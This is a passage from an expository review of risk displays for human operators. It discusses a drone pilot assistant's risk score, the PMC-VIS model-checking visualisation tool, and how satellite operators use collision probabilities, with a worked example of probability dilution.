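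Ratings of workload, situation awareness and trust did not differ significantly. A pilot who never notices a failing battery has no reason to report a heavy workload or poor awareness, so these questionnaires could easily fail to measure the assistant's main benefit. The pilots valued the assistant, and nine strongly agreed that it was useful for the mission.

The experiment can't show whether the risk score helped, because the score, graph, messages and recommendations appeared together. A simple battery alarm might have worked just as well. The researchers also scripted the scores and recommendations to fit each problem, so the pilots never had to reject bad advice. Nine of the ten pilots followed the recommendations in both missions, and the tenth acted before a recommendation arrived.

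The score also had no exact meaning as a probability. It covered the risk of injury, loss of a drone, a late finish and excessive workload, and the researchers described its values as an early attempt. But because a number from 0 to 100 looks like a percentage, a pilot could read a green 49 as a 49% chance of failure. For the robot in the worked example, any chance of failure above 29% is a reason to defer. If a score is not a probability, the display should show what it measures and change colour where the right decision changes.

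Several pilots wanted to see the reasons for a recommendation without having to ask for them. Controlled studies of transparency support this request, because many participants did not open optional details.

### Why analysts need a different tool

*PMC-VIS* (Korn, Méndez and colleagues, 2023) presents an interactive tool for exploring a model and its verification results. The tool connects the PRISM model checker to a web page that draws the model as a graph of states and actions. Large models don't fit on a screen, so users start with a few states and reveal their neighbours step by step.

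Below the graph, a parallel coordinates plot has one axis for each calculated quantity, such as the probability of success or the energy used. Each state is a line that crosses every axis at that state's value. Users can drag along part of an axis to select only the states with values in that range.

Korn and colleagues demonstrate the tool on a 93,588-state model that assigns tasks to servers. Its 84 initial states represent different server setups. They first select the setups with the highest maximum probability of completing all the tasks. From these, they keep the ones with low minimum and maximum energy use, which leaves three setups.

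The limit on maximum energy use matters because the best values for two quantities may require different actions, such as driving a robot slowly for one and fast for the other. A low maximum ensures that energy use stays low whichever actions the system takes. An analyst can be expected to know this, but an operator may not.

Analysts and operators also have different questions. An analyst wants to know whether the model is right and which design to choose, and can spend hours changing the model and rerunning it. An operator must choose among a few actions, often within minutes. For the robot in the worked example, an analyst might notice that the third attempt has the same odds as the first and correct the model. The operator needs the resulting probability, the main causes of failure and perhaps a comparison with one or two other robots.

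Korn and colleagues illustrate PMC-VIS with usage scenarios and measure its speed, but they do not report a user study. The tool therefore offers ideas for an operator's display but no evidence about how to design one.

*Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (Baier, Klatt and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, starts from one failed run and calculates how much each state contributed to the failure, which could help analysts explain it. A state has some responsibility if a different choice there, perhaps combined with different choices elsewhere, could have made the difference between failure and success. TU Dresden's *PMC-VIS* project page lists an October 2026 paper on integrating explanation tools into PMC-VIS. An operator's display could use such results to show the step where a mission is likely to go wrong, but a responsibility value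 is not a probability and should be labelled if it appears beside one.

### How satellite operators use a collision probability

Satellite operators must decide whether to move a satellite to avoid another object, often debris. A US Space Force squadron tracks objects in orbit and issues messages about predicted close approaches. According to *Collision avoidance*, a page from the German space agency DLR, the squadron generated about 600,000 messages a day in 2023, three times as many as in 2020.

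Software screens these messages and calculates the collision probability from the predicted paths, their uncertainties and the sizes of the two objects. NASA's software uses more accurate methods only when a case needs them (Hall, Baars and Casali, 2023). Specialists then examine the most serious cases, which gives the operator their analysis as well as the probability, and people make the final decision.

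Funke, Bastida Virgili and colleagues (2018), in a presentation from the European Space Agency (ESA), give a typical collision probability threshold of 1 in 10,000 one day before the closest approach. Managers choose the threshold by comparing how much risk it removes with how many manoeuvres it requires. The 1 in 10,000 threshold typically removes 90% of the accumulated collision risk and requires one to three manoeuvres a year.

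The threshold also implies an assumption about how much worse a collision is than a manoeuvre. If a manoeuvre removes the whole risk, it is worth making when the collision probability times the loss from a collision exceeds the loss from the manoeuvre. A threshold of 1 in 10,000 therefore suits a collision loss 10,000 times as large as the manoeuvre loss. ESA (2021) gives the example of a 15-second manoeuvre that interrupted a satellite's work for eight hours. Ten thousand such interruptions add up to about nine years of lost operation, a plausible collision loss for a satellite with most of its life ahead of it. Fuel and staff time would add to the manoeuvre loss, and debris would add to the collision loss.

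The success of this practice is hard to judge because there is no control group of similar satellites with a different threshold or display. Collisions are also too rare for a good safety record to show that the practice works. If each manoeuvre removes a collision risk of 5 in 10,000 and each satellite makes two a year, an operator of 20 satellites could ignore all these warnings for 20 years and still have a 67% chance of avoiding a collision.

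### When worse data lower the probability

Collision probability has a known deficiency called probability dilution, which Hejduk, Snow and Newman (2019) discuss in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events*. If the objects' positions are very uncertain, the calculation spreads the possible miss distances so widely that little of the probability falls on a collision.

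Suppose two objects have a combined radius R of 10 metres, and the best estimate is that they will pass at a distance d of 200 metres. If the uncertainty is a bell curve with the same standard deviation σ in both directions across their path, the collision probability is approximately

R² / (2σ²) × e^(−d² / (2σ²)).

| Standard deviation of the position | Collision probability | Decision at a threshold of 1 in 10,000 |
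|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.07 in 10,000 | Stay |
| 140 m | 9 in 10,000 | Move |
| 1,000 m | 0.5 in 10,000 | Stay |

The probability is low in the first row because good tracking data show that the objects will almost certainly miss each other, and in the last row because the data give little indication of where they will pass. An operator who saw only the probability could wrongly conclude that the last case is as safe as the first.

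If the stated uncertainty is accurate, the figure in the last row is correct, and about 0.5 in 10,000 such encounters will end in a collision. An operator who had to decide immediately could reasonably choose not to move the satellite. But if better tracking reduced the standard deviation to 100 metres, there would be about a 4% chance that the new probability exceeded the threshold, and those cases would account for about 98% of the original collision risk. If the better data arrived in time, an operator who waited for it could avoid most of the risk while moving the satellite in only about 1 in 25 such encounters.

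The display should therefore show the probability, the quality of the tracking data, whether better data could change the decision, and when those data will arrive. ISO (2021), a technical report from the International Organization for Standardization, lists the quality of orbit data among the additional information for judging what to do. For the last row, a display might read: "Collision probability: 0.5 in 10,000. Position poorly known. New tracking could change the decision."

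A trend line alone could mislead the operator here. If tracking improves while the estimated distance stays at 200 metres, the collision probability rises from 0.5 to 9 in 10,000 and then falls to 0.07 in 10,000. The rise looks as if the objects were moving onto a collision course, although only the tracking data have changed. A second line showing the position uncertainty would let the operator see why the probability changed.

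Dilution can also affect verification of robot missions. If a robot is aiming for the centre of a goal, worse position data usually lower its chance of stopping within ten metres of the goal, so the displayed result becomes more cautious. But if failure means hitting a small obstacle, worse data can spread the robot's possible positions away from the obstacle and raise the probability of mission success. Designers can check for this by rerunning the verification with larger position errors. If the probability of success rises, the display should show a warning about the position data with any high figure.
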